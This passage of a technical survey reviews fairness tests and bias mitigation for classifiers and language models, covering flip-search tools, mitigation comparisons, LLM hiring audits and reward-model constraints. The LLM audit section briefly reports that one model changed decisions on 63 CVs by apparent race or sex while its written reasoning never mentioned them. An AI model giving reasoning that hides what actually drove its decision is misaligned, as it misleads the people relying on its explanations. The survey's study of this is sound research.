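Photographs have no column for sex, so *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) applies gradients to the patterns that an image classifier has learned internally. For each misclassified photograph, the method adjusts the classifier's internal values slightly in the direction that would correct the error. A pattern is suspect if it tends to appear when the adjustment corrects a missed case and to disappear when it corrects a false alarm. In a classifier trained to recognise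 blond hair in CelebA, suppressing the suspect patterns raised accuracy in the worst-served group by up to 10.4 points. But the patterns correlated only weakly with recorded sex, so the method found features that caused errors without clearly identifying them as proxies for sex.

### Attributions and gaps between groups

Attributions can show how a classifier reaches a gap of zero. In the toy experiment by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, training for parity changed the formula from 0.7u + 0.7r to 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, where u is a measurement and r is group membership. At first, group 1 had an average advantage of 1.4, half from u and half from r. Afterwards, u added 0.6 to group 1's average and r subtracted 0.6, so the difference between the groups' averages disappeared. The classifier still used group membership, but the derivative with respect to r had changed from 0.7 to −0.6.

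Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, extend this arithmetic to neural networks whose last layer is a weighted sum of internal features. Each feature contributes its value times its weight. Among people with the same label, the differences between a group's average contributions and everyone's add up exactly to the difference in average score. The cancellation ratio measures how much of them disappears in the sum:

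1 − |difference in average score| / sum of |differences in contributions|

The experiments used 960 models trained to recognise either malignant skin lesions in women and men or glaucoma in three racial groups. In the best models trained with an ordinary equalized-odds penalty, the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83. Adding many small differences of both signs always produces some cancellation, so these figures do not prove that training offset one bias with another.

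When Özbulak and colleagues also penalised the differences in contributions, the ratio fell to between 0.29 and 0.46. The equalized-odds difference fell by 9% to 39%, with little change in accuracy. The improvement in equalized odds is less certain than it looks, because the combined methods had more chances to achieve a small gap by luck. The researchers tried 25 settings for each combined method but only five for each ordinary one, and selected the best by their results on the test data.

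*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the attributions of similar people. It pairs people with their closest match in the other group, calculates SHAP values for both and tests whether the two sets of values differ. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a training penalty, using gradients because SHAP was too slow. In experiments on one synthetic and six real datasets, the penalty also improved demographic parity. Training directly for parity on biased data, however, made the classifier favour the disadvantaged group to offset the bias towards the other group in the data, much as in the toy experiment.

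The gradient penalty can miss a classifier's reliance on sex. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, everyone has the same gradient, so the penalty is zero no matter how much weight sex has. SHAP values would reveal this reliance, because they depend on each person's sex as well as on the weight given to sex.

*FairSHAP* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reducing the protected attribute's effect on individual predictions also limits the parity gap, the difference between groups' average scores, because the features involved tend to correlate with the attribute. This limit must depend on an assumption about proxies, because the rule requiring five years of experience has a flip rate of zero but a parity gap of 30 points.

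None of these studies compares the parity gap to the derivative with respect to the protected attribute, both before and after mitigation. Such direct comparisons appear to be rare, and the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still describes attribution-based measures of fair procedure as an "emerging body of work".

### How mitigation changes explanations

Anderson and Visweswaran ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value before and after exponentiated gradient reduction, then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Despite its name, exponentiated gradient reduction is a mitigation method, not a gradient-based fairness test. The AFib dataset covers patients with an irregular heartbeat, and the task is to predict major bleeding.

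| Model | Urinary infections (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | AFib (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

With seven features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.96, so the logistic regression's explanation for urinary infections hardly changed. The neural networks' explanations changed most on the two small datasets, but the mitigated network for urinary infections detected almost no cases, so its new ranking explains a nearly useless classifier. On COMPAS, the random forest's explanation changed more for Black defendants (correlation 0.72) than for the others (0.87).

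Anderson and Visweswaran mark many of the rankings as significantly different, but the mark only means that their test failed to rule out a correlation of zero, which often happens with so few features. The random forest's correlation of 0.93 for urinary infections has the mark, while a correlation of 0.76 for non-Black patients in the AFib data does not. The correlations themselves are more informative than the marks, although retraining without mitigation might also have changed the rankings.

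Rankings by absolute value also omit direction. In the toy experiment, group membership and the measurement had weights of equal size both before and after training for parity, so a ranking would show no change, even though membership of group 1 had gone from an advantage to a penalty. To find out whether mitigation stopped a classifier from using race, an auditor needs the size and sign of race's attribution, not just its rank.

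### Searching for flips with ADF

Gradients can also guide a search for records that fail the attribute-flip test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, describe a program called ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder). It adapts a technique for fooling neural networks with slightly altered inputs. Its global search looks for varied starting cases:

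1. Take a record from the training data.
2. Try every other value of the protected attribute. If the decision changes, save the record and stop.
3. Otherwise, keep the altered version whose score differs most from the original's.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every other feature, for both versions.
5. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign, move that feature by one unit in the direction that increases the loss. Make the same change to both versions.
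6. Reset any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted one, and return to step 2, up to ten times.

These steps tend to push both versions toward the decision threshold. For instance, the man with a logit of 4 would have a logit of 3.2 as a woman, so the classifier accepts both versions. If changes to other features lower both logits by 3.5, to 0.5 and −0.3, the decision depends on sex.

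The local search then looks for more cases near each one found. It changes one feature at a time by one unit, up or down at random, and picks features with small gradients more often because changing them is less likely to move either version across the threshold. ADF makes 1,000 such attempts for each starting case.

On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, ADF generated 259,227 different records and found flips in 47,644 of them. AEQUITAS, an older program that does not use gradients, generated 32,148 records and found 2,930 flips. ADF took 79 seconds to find 1,000 flips, while AEQUITAS took 158 seconds.

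### EIDIG, DICE and MAFT

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) introduced EIDIG, which speeds up the same two-stage search. EIDIG saves a step by calculating the gradient of the output instead of the loss. Its global search combines each new gradient with earlier ones, which helps it avoid getting stuck, and its local search reuses gradient information for several steps. EIDIG found 19% more cases than the best earlier method, with a reported speedup of 121%.

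*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents DICE, which is designed to distinguish mild cases from severe ones. For each record, DICE tries every combination of protected attributes and groups the resulting scores, putting scores more than 2.5 points apart in different groups. With k groups, the record's severity is log₂ k bits. If 16 combinations of sex, race and age produce four groups, the severity is 2 bits, and if they produce 16, it is 4 bits. The global search follows gradients that should increase the number of groups. In an hour on Adult, DICE generated 230,593 cases and identified six with the maximum severity. However, the measure counts distinct scores, so a record can seem severe even if all its scores are on the same side of the threshold.

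In 15 minutes on the Adult dataset, DICE found about 79,000 cases where changing a person's sex changed the prediction, compared with 18,200 for ADF. Across all the datasets and attributes, DICE took an average of 57 seconds to find 1,000 cases, and ADF took 179. However, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) left DICE out of the main experiments in *Dissecting Global Search* because it took more than four times as long for only a slight increase in cases.

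ADF, EIDIG and DICE need access to the inside of the network. MAFT, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, needs only its scores. It keeps EIDIG's search but estimates the gradient by increasing one feature at a time by a small amount h:

estimated gradient = (f(x with feature i increased by h) − f(x)) / h

The network can process all these altered records in one batch. MAFT found 5.6% more cases than EIDIG but was 16% slower, and neither difference was statistically significant. It found 7.9% more cases than ADF and was 71% faster. Its developers recommend setting h to 1, the smallest step between categories in their data, so that the "gradient" is the effect of a one-unit change. For a protected attribute coded 0 and 1, the same calculation would give the jump that the slope does not capture in the steep gate.

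### What the number of cases measures

Developers of these programs compare them by the number of cases they find, which depends on both the search and the classifier. Quan and colleagues ran six programs on the same neural networks. Their own program, GRFT, uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. It combines the records with the largest score differences into new records, then makes random changes to them. The table gives the number of flips each program found on Adult.

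| Program | Flips for sex | Flips for race |
|---|---|---|
| ADF | 50,331 | 45,150 |
| EIDIG | 57,130 | 53,986 |
| NeuronFair | 22,366 | 37,366 |
| ExpGA | 2,831 | 33 |
| Latent Imitator | 30,194 | 17,848 |
| GRFT | 222,461 | 400,136 |

The programs' results differ on whether sex or race produces more flips. Across all the unmitigated networks, GRFT took an average of 68 seconds to search from 1,000 starting records, while EIDIG took more than three hours. These results suggest that gradient guidance is neither necessary for a search nor always the fastest option.

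The share of generated records that flip is a poor measure of how often a classifier discriminates. When only sex was changed, predictions flipped for 18% of the records ADF generated on Adult, but for only 3.14% of randomly generated records in the same network. ADF's search moves toward the decision threshold, where flips are common. Any logistic regression with a non-zero coefficient for sex will have flips there if the other features can bring the logit close enough to zero. More features and possible values allow more such records, even if few real applicants resemble them.

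A search is useful for finding examples of a problem, particularly when flips are rare, but flips may exist even if it finds none. Counts before and after mitigation are more comparable when the program, starting records and number of attempts stay the same. Even then, mitigation can make the search less effective. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer models have smoother gradients, which give gradient-based programs less guidance.

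### Are the generated people realistic?

ADF's check on tabular data only ensures that each value is within its permitted range. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, the starting record from Adult has the code 100 for country of origin, meaning unknown. The gradient step lowers the code to 99, and the program then changes it to 39 because the list of countries ends there. The person now has a specific country of origin, and the decision depends on sex. Country codes have no natural order, so lowering one has no meaning.

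The same step also raised the person's weekly hours from 40 to 41 and changed three other coded features. Each value is valid alone, but the program doesn't check whether the combination makes sense. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic combinations of protected attributes can make DICE overstate discrimination. They suggest rules to exclude such combinations, such as a married person below a certain age.

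The networks may also be unrepresentative. ADF's network for German Credit had an accuracy of 100%, whereas a similar six-layer network in the MAFT study had 78%. ADF's network had probably memorised its small dataset, so its flips may be poor evidence of how a properly trained classifier behaves.

### Does retraining on the cases help?

Developers can add the generated cases to the training data so that the classifier learns to treat both versions of a record alike. Retraining with a random 5% of ADF's cases reduced the share of random records whose prediction flips when sex is changed from 3.14% to 1.65% on the Adult dataset. The average reduction over three tabular datasets was 57%. EIDIG's developers report a reduction of 80%, with a limited loss of accuracy.

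Quan and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that adds a copy of every training record with the protected attribute changed but the same label. The table shows how many flips GRFT found, averaged over the protected attributes tested. The Bank dataset covers customers' decisions to open a deposit account, and LSAC covers law students.

| Dataset | Original network | Retrained on EIDIG's cases | Trained with flipped copies |
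|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 476,989 | 92,804 | 7,284 |
| Bank | 138,389 | 91,530 | 7,931 |
| German Credit | 367,765 | 144,650 | 14,773 |
| COMPAS | 372 | 928 | 241 |
| LSAC | 545,584 | 405,760 | 5,858 |

Retraining on EIDIG's cases helped on four datasets but increased the number of flips on COMPAS. Retraining on flipped copies of real records worked much better and requires no search. Quan and colleagues propose penalizing the score difference between a record and its flipped versions, and this left 60% fewer flips than the copies did.

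Retraining also looks more effective when the program that supplied the retraining cases is used to test the result. After retraining on EIDIG's cases, the number of flips EIDIG found on German Credit fell by 92%, but the number GRFT found fell by only 61%. On LSAC, the reductions were 56% and 26%. Retraining apparently removed a larger share of the kinds of flips that EIDIG tends to find than of other kinds.

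Like deleting the protected attribute, passing this test completely would still leave proxies in place. *Latent Imitator* (2023) searches for more natural-looking cases. Retraining on them improved two measures of individual fairness by 46% and 33%, but narrowed the parity gap, a measure of group fairness, by only 10%.

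## What the tests show before and after mitigation

Researchers have to run several tests on the same classifier, before and after mitigation, to find out how often success on one test carries over to another. *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) does this for nine mitigation methods.

### Nine methods on four datasets

Zhang and Sun trained one neural network on each of four datasets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and Bank. They tested each protected attribute alone and, where a dataset had two, both together. This gave ten combinations. When they tested two attributes together, the gap was the largest difference between any two of the four groups. These are the results before mitigation:

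| Dataset (accuracy) | Protected attribute | Parity gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (81.7%) | Sex | 24.9 | 10.3% |
| | Race | 11.9 | 11.7% |
| | Sex and race | 30.6 | 17.9% |
| German Credit (63.3%) | Sex | 3.1 | 7.8% |
| | Age | 9.5 | 15.0% |
| | Sex and age | 13.3 | 17.2% |
| Bank (90.0%) | Age | 4.7 | 1.4% |
| COMPAS (72.7%) | Sex | 22.7 | 7.6% |
| | Race | 15.1 | 2.8% |
| | Sex and race | 30.1 | 8.3% |

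The two tests already rank the networks differently. The parity gap for race is larger on COMPAS than on Adult, but the flip rate is a quarter as high. On German Credit, changing a person's sex flips 7.8% of decisions, although men's and women's rates differ by only 3.1 percentage points.

Attributions also don't always match flips. Barach calculated the share of each decision's attribution that came from the protected attributes and tried to use it to identify flips. The AUC was 0.265, worse than guessing, because the share doesn't reflect how far a person is from the threshold.

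### Effects on the parity gap

Two of Zhang and Sun's nine methods change the data: reweighing and the disparate impact remover. Four change the training: adversarial debiasing, exponentiated gradient reduction, the meta fair classifier, and the prejudice remover, which penalises dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute. The other three adjust decisions: reject-option classification, equalized-odds post-processing, and a variant of equalized-odds post-processing that works with calibrated scores.

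The parity gap grew in 18 of 90 cases (nine methods applied to ten combinations). Most of the 18 involved methods that change the training or the decisions. On Adult, for example, equalized-odds post-processing narrowed the gap for sex by about 4 points but widened the gap for race by about 20. The method may still have equalized error rates, since groups with equal error rates can have a large parity gap when their base rates differ.

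Reweighing narrowed the gap in all ten combinations with little loss of accuracy. Exponentiated gradient reduction narrowed the gap in nine and nearly eliminated the gap for sex on Adult. The exception was age on German Credit, where the gap grew by 6 points while accuracy rose by 4. Reject-option classification narrowed the gap in seven combinations, including all three on COMPAS, where it did better than any other method.

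### Effects on flips

Zhang and Sun left the disparate impact remover out of their flip rate results. The toolkit they used deletes the protected attributes by default when it applies this method, so the flip rate is zero whether or not the method has made the classifier fairer.

The other eight methods gave very different results from those for the parity gap:

- Reweighing raised the flip rate in eight of the ten combinations, despite narrowing the gap in all ten.
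- Reject-option classification raised it in all ten.
- The methods that change the training reduced it most consistently. All four did so on Adult, and the meta fair classifier improved both measures in eight combinations.

The three methods that adjust decisions raised the flip rate by 18% to 24% on average. These figures appear to be percentage points, which would mean the flip rate roughly tripled from an average of 10%.

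Zhang and Sun used these results to design a procedure for choosing a method. It fixes each input and each internal unit of the network at a range of values and measures the network's unfairness at each value. If the effect on unfairness varies more among the inputs than among the internal units, the procedure recommends changing the data. Otherwise, it recommends changing the training. When the goal was to reduce flips, it recommended changing the training in eight of ten combinations. The procedure chooses only the type of method, so a developer still has to compare the methods within that type.

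### How far to trust these results

Some of Zhang and Sun's numbers appear to be wrong. They report that reject-option classification lowers accuracy on COMPAS by 35% in one place, over 30% in another and over 40% in a third. If these are percentage points, a loss of 35 would leave an accuracy of about 38%, and reversing every decision would give 62%. Mixing up the favourable and unfavourable labels could produce such a result. They also report that reweighing produced a 10.1-point improvement for age on German Credit, where the original gap was only 9.5 points.

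The German Credit network was a poor starting point as well. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate than using the network. All four methods that change the training raised its accuracy, but the gains may be due more to the network's low initial accuracy than to the methods.

Even the good results for training-time methods need checking, because a classifier that refuses everyone also has no parity gap and no flips. The meta fair classifier lowered accuracy by about 13% on average. Its selection rates would show whether it improved both measures by giving nearly everyone the same answer, as learned fair representations did in Goethals, Calders and Martens's experiment.

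Results from one dataset may not hold on a similar one. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) estimated causal graphs from datasets, changed some of the links and generated new data from the altered graphs. They then tested group-specific thresholds and the calibrated variant of equalized-odds post-processing on it. In most cases, the methods' effect on group fairness was unstable. The study did not measure flips.

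### Why adjusting decisions creates flips

A rule that treats men and women differently near the threshold gives different decisions to a man and a woman with the same score. Suppose the ten applicants' scores would stay the same if their sex changed. With a single threshold of 50%, the flip rate is zero and the parity gap is 40 points. Reject-option classification with a band from 30% to 70% accepts every woman in the band and refuses every man. The band contains the woman with 40% and the men with 69% and 30%. The parity gap disappears, but changing the sex of any of these three applicants now reverses the decision, so the flip rate rises to 30%.

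Group-specific thresholds of 40% for women and 80% for men have the same effect. One man and two women have scores between the thresholds, so the flip rate is again 30%. In general, if the score does not depend on sex, the flip rate equals the share of people whose scores fall between the two thresholds. That share rises as the thresholds are moved further apart to close the gap.

When the score does depend on sex, an adjustment can remove flips. If a classifier takes 15 points off every woman's score, lowering the women's threshold by 15 points cancels the penalty exactly. But closing the parity gap usually takes a larger adjustment, because part of the gap comes from proxies such as experience. The extra adjustment creates flips in the opposite direction.

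### Why reweighing can create flips

A classifier trained with reweighing can learn different rules for men and women, even though reweighing has no explicit rule for either. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of experienced applicants and 20% of the rest, regardless of sex. Half the applicants are men and half are women, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women are experienced. The employer therefore accepts 56% of men and 38% of women.

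Reweighing makes these two rates equal by giving more weight to accepted women and rejected men. In the weighted data, the acceptance rate among experienced applicants is 85% for women and 74% for men. Among inexperienced applicants, it is 27% for women and 15% for men. A classifier that has sex as an input will learn to favour women over men with the same experience, although the employer did not.

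The same kind of offsetting occurs in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's toy experiment, and it probably explains some of the flips that Zhang and Sun found. Whether the offsetting is a fault depends on why women have less experience.

### Gender in language classifiers

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, compared two kinds of mitigation for text classifiers. They found only one earlier study that had evaluated such classifiers with both statistical and causal tests. Their two tasks were predicting a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography and recognising toxic comments about women or men.

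The group methods were reweighing, oversampling (repeating examples from under-represented groups) and undersampling (dropping examples from over-represented ones). The alternative was counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each training text with the gendered words swapped.

The researchers' "causal" metric is the average effect of swapping those words, so it is an attribute-flip test, not a measure of counterfactual fairness in Kusner's sense. Because it is an average, flips in opposite directions cancel out. In the biographies, the swaps covered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" but not first names.

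The table combines results for two language models, ALBERT on occupations and BERT on toxicity. All figures are in percentage points. For occupations, the group gap is the typical difference between women's and men's true-positive rates, and the swap effect is the typical change in that rate. For toxicity, a negative gap means the classifier marked comments about women as toxic less often, and a positive swap effect means female words made a "toxic" label more likely.

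| Method | Occupations: group gap | Occupations: swap effect | Toxicity: group gap | Toxicity: swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 7.85 | 2.57 | −2.79 | +0.89 |
| Oversampling | 6.43 | 1.59 | −1.21 | +1.33 |
| Undersampling | 5.60 | 0.53 | −1.54 | +1.67 |
| Reweighing | 4.27 | 0.39 | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| Swapped copies | 7.27 | 0.21 | −3.02 | +0.25 |
| Oversampling and swapped copies | 5.40 | 0.13 | −2.09 | +0.18 |
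| Undersampling and swapped copies | 4.97 | 0.17 | −1.90 | +0.11 |
| Reweighing and swapped copies | 4.30 | 0.14 | −1.76 | +0.33 |

Training on swapped copies nearly eliminated the swap effect in both tasks but hardly changed the group gap. The group methods narrowed the gap in both tasks. They also reduced the swap effect for occupations but increased it for toxicity.

The signs in the toxicity columns suggest why. The unmitigated classifier marked comments about women as toxic less often overall, yet female words by themselves made a toxic label more likely. To narrow the gap, a method has to raise the toxicity scores of comments about women. Giving more weight to female words does this, but it also strengthens their existing effect. Among comments that really were toxic, the swap effect rose from 2.3 points to about 5.

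Combining the two approaches worked well for occupations. Reweighing with swapped copies cut the gap as much as reweighing alone, reduced the swap effect further, and kept accuracy within 0.1 points of the unmitigated 95.49%. For toxicity, the combinations improved both measures but left a wider gap than the group methods alone. The wider gap may not be a problem, because 10.0% of comments about women and 12.1% of those about men in the training data are labelled toxic. A perfect classifier would therefore have a gap of about −2.1 points, close to what the combinations achieved.

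In a further experiment, Chen, Ji and Evans trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, then set the weights of the gendered words to zero. The swap effect vanished for every occupation, but most occupations still had a group gap. With the original weights, the group gap and the swap effect pointed in opposite directions for seven occupations. For instance, the classifier recognised female DJs 11.5 points less often than male ones, although female words slightly helped it recognise DJs.

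The tests cover only two tasks and compare only women and men, so they are a narrow basis for general conclusions. But the finding that each method mainly improves the metric it targets agrees with Jung and colleagues' results for photographs. There, training on edited pairs made classifications more stable but did not narrow the gap in error rates.

### Instructions to language models

Employers now use general-purpose language models to screen applicants, and the simplest mitigation is to tell the model not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on real CVs from IT workers, changing the names to suggest a different race or sex. With a short, simple prompt, the instructions made interview rates for Black and white candidates nearly equal.

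Anti-bias instructions stopped working when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. After Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 2 to 11 points. The models also favoured women over men, but by less. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

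Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases.

### Editing a model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks then tried a mitigation that works inside the model. They averaged the model's internal activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the scaled difference between the averages as a "race direction". They found a gender direction in the same way. For each direction, the method changes every activation v as follows:

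v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint, so the groups no longer differ along u.

In the four models with downloadable weights, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers could not apply the method to the commercial models because it needs access to their activations.

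These results are differences in interview rates between versions of the same CVs. Decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out, so a gap below 1 point does not prove that few decisions changed.

### Gaps and flips in newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports both figures for 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans.

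GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points and gave the two candidates different decisions in 5.8% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, favoured Black names by 3.0 points and gave different decisions in 15.2% of pairs. Llama's two figures imply that it accepted only the candidate with the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and only the one with the white name in about 1,460. The 3-point gap alone therefore greatly understates how often the name affected the decision.

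None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear preference. On gender, ten of twelve newer models favoured women. These preferences match the direction of Karvonen and Marks's results, even though the prompts in these tests contained no instruction against discrimination. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models after the initial training caused the shift, but they did not compare the same model before and after such training. Some of the reversals may also be reactions to particular names rather than to race.

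Two other hiring audits address this kind of noise. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compares the effect of adding a demographic signal to a CV with the variation between repeated runs. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) altered 100 candidates' records in ten ways and applied several metrics to a system that matches candidates to jobs. Score changes and differences in error rates stayed within the set limits, but two ranking metrics gave borderline results. One of these came from the neutral baseline, so it may reflect instability in the ranking rather than bias.

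### Fairness in reward models

Developers also use classifiers called reward models to train language models. A reward model learns from people's preferences which of two answers is better, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds fairness constraints to reward model training. The constraints were first tested on an ordinary classification task, predicting employment from US census data.

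Their "counterfactual fairness" constraint is not a causal test. It requires equal average predictions for the groups at each level of a permitted attribute, such as education, and never changes anyone's record. The table therefore compares three group metrics, all in percentage points:

| Training | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap at equal levels of the permitted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
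| No mitigation | 87.7% | 3.7 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Adjusted decisions | 87.9% | 2.6 | 10.9 | 6.3 |
| Constraint on parity | 88.9% | 0.7 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Constraint on equalized odds | 88.4% | 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Constraint at each permitted level | 88.4% | 1.8 | 10.5 | 4.2 |

Each constraint did best on its own metric. Training for parity cut the parity gap by four fifths but left the equalized-odds gap unchanged. The equalized-odds figures are uncertain, however. The gap without mitigation was 11.2 ± 13.2 points.

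Choi and colleagues then trained reward models for three small language models and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. On questions that did not contain enough information to answer, training for parity reduced Gemma 2's bias score from 14.7 to 6.8, but the 14.7 is a previously published figure, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. For the other two models, which the researchers tested themselves, the scores fell from about 12 to 9. Neither experiment measured flips, so neither shows whether the constraints stop a model from treating two otherwise identical people differently.

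### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

Individual fairness requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. The attribute-flip test checks a special case of this, pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute. Methods that close the parity gap often cause such pairs to receive different predictions, so many researchers conclude that individual and group fairness conflict.

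*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Individual fairness requires deciding which people count as similar, and that decision involves a view about injustice. Suppose a college believes that discrimination lowers one group's entrance exam scores by 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1,600. This version of individual fairness leads to much the same admissions as demographic parity.

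If the college thinks personal choices explain the difference, it can compare raw scores. Calibration, which allows different admission rates, is a suitable group metric for this view. Each view therefore has an individual and a group version, and the conflict arises only when someone combines the individual version of one view with the group version of the other.

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that there is a conflict under a fixed measure of similarity. Their strict definition limits how much two people's outcomes can differ, whatever their groups:

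difference in outcomes < K × difference in qualifications

Because K is a constant, the permitted difference in outcomes shrinks to zero as two people's qualifications become identical, so equally qualified people must get the same outcome regardless of group. However, the most accurate way to achieve parity is to shift the groups' scores until their distributions match. Unless the distributions already match, people from different groups who had the same original score get different new scores. Xu and Strohmer consider only the most accurate solutions because a classifier that gives everyone the same score would satisfy both conditions but be useless.

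A looser definition allows a compromise by requiring that people whose original scores differ by less than ε get final scores that differ by less than δ. Suppose men score 10 points higher than women on average, the distributions otherwise have the same shape, and the groups are of equal size. Full parity lowers men's scores by 5 points and raises women's by 5, so a man and a woman who started with the same score end up 10 points apart. If ε is 2 and δ is 6, the correction can move such a pair at most 4 points apart, because people who start almost 2 points apart must still end up less than 6 apart. A 4-point correction reduces the gap between the group averages from 10 points to 6.

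The theorem does not refute Binns, because it depends on comparing people by their original scores. If the decision-maker regards a woman with 60 points as similar to a man with 70, full parity gives both of them 65. But the theorem does show that under Binns's solution, a man and a woman with identical records still get different scores, and the decision-maker has to defend this by arguing that the records reflect unequal circumstances.

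Binns expects real conflicts to be rare once people have stated their assumptions. That seems optimistic, because people often agree that a difference between groups has several causes but disagree about how much each contributes, so they will also disagree about how large the correction should be. The law may also forbid using group membership in a decision even where everyone agrees on the cause.

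The same reasoning applies to mitigated classifiers. If reweighing creates flips that favour women, they may be a deliberate correction for discrimination that the records do not show. Flips that favour men in some cases and women in others are harder to defend as a correction.

### What each test can detect

The table includes the probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the protected attribute from a model's internal representation.

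| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | Different rates of favourable decisions, including those due to proxies | Levelling down, poor choices within groups, and unequal treatment that cancels out | Decisions and group membership |
| Equalized odds and equal opportunity | Different error rates between groups | Bias in the labels, and flips that cancel out | Decisions, group membership and reliable labels |
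| Attribute-flip test | Decisions that depend directly on the protected attribute | Proxies, and any influence too small to change a decision | The ability to run the classifier on altered records |
| Counterfactual fairness | Direct effects of the attribute and effects through the features it influences | Effects that the causal model omits or gets wrong | A causal model and, usually, estimates of hidden factors |
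| Gradient as a measure of sensitivity | How strongly the score responds to small changes in an input | Sudden jumps between groups, and proxies | Access to the model's gradients, or estimates from its scores |
| Gradient-guided search | Examples of flips, even rare ones | How many real people the flips affect | Gradients or scores, and starting records |
| Probe | Information about the protected attribute inside the model | Whether the model uses that information in its decisions | Internal representations and group membership |

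## When a classifier infers the protected attribute from other features

Many bias-mitigation methods use people's sex during training to close the parity gap but produce a classifier that doesn't take sex as an input. Such a classifier automatically passes the attribute-flip test, but it can still treat the sexes differently through proxies. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call these methods disparate learning processes in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* and doubt that they avoid disparate treatment.

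### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women, and an employer who hired based on experience alone. An applicant with 9 years of experience had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had about a 99% chance. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women averaged 5, so the employer hired far more men. The records also included hair length, which did not affect hiring but was longer on average for women.

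An ordinary classifier trained on these records selected people by experience. The researchers trained a second classifier for parity, using a method that limits the correlation between sex and the classifier's score. The second classifier brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than twelve years of experience lost the job because their hair was short, and several long-haired men gained it despite having too little experience.

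On average in the simulation, women's hair is about 10 units longer than men's, and men have six more years of experience. A score that adds 0.6 years of experience for each unit of hair length therefore gives both sexes nearly the same average. A woman with 13 years of experience and 5 units of hair scores 16, while a man with nine years and 20 units scores 21. He scores higher despite having four fewer years of experience because the classifier, which cannot use sex directly, raises the scores of people who resemble women in the data.

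How closely this bonus follows sex depends on how much the other features reveal. If some calculation g recovers sex exactly from the other features x, then any rule f that uses sex has an equivalent that does not:

f(x, sex) = f(x, g(x))

A sufficiently flexible classifier trained for parity can then do everything a classifier with a sex column can do. Lipton and colleagues argue that it deserves no less legal suspicion. If the features reveal sex only partly, as hair length does, the classifier misjudges some people's sex, and the correction disadvantages women who resemble men in those features. Parity training also gives developers a reason to collect features that predict sex, even ones irrelevant to the job.

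### University admissions and public datasets

The researchers repeated the test on records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Faculty had approved men and women at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. They trained two logistic regressions without a sex column, one in the ordinary way and one for parity.

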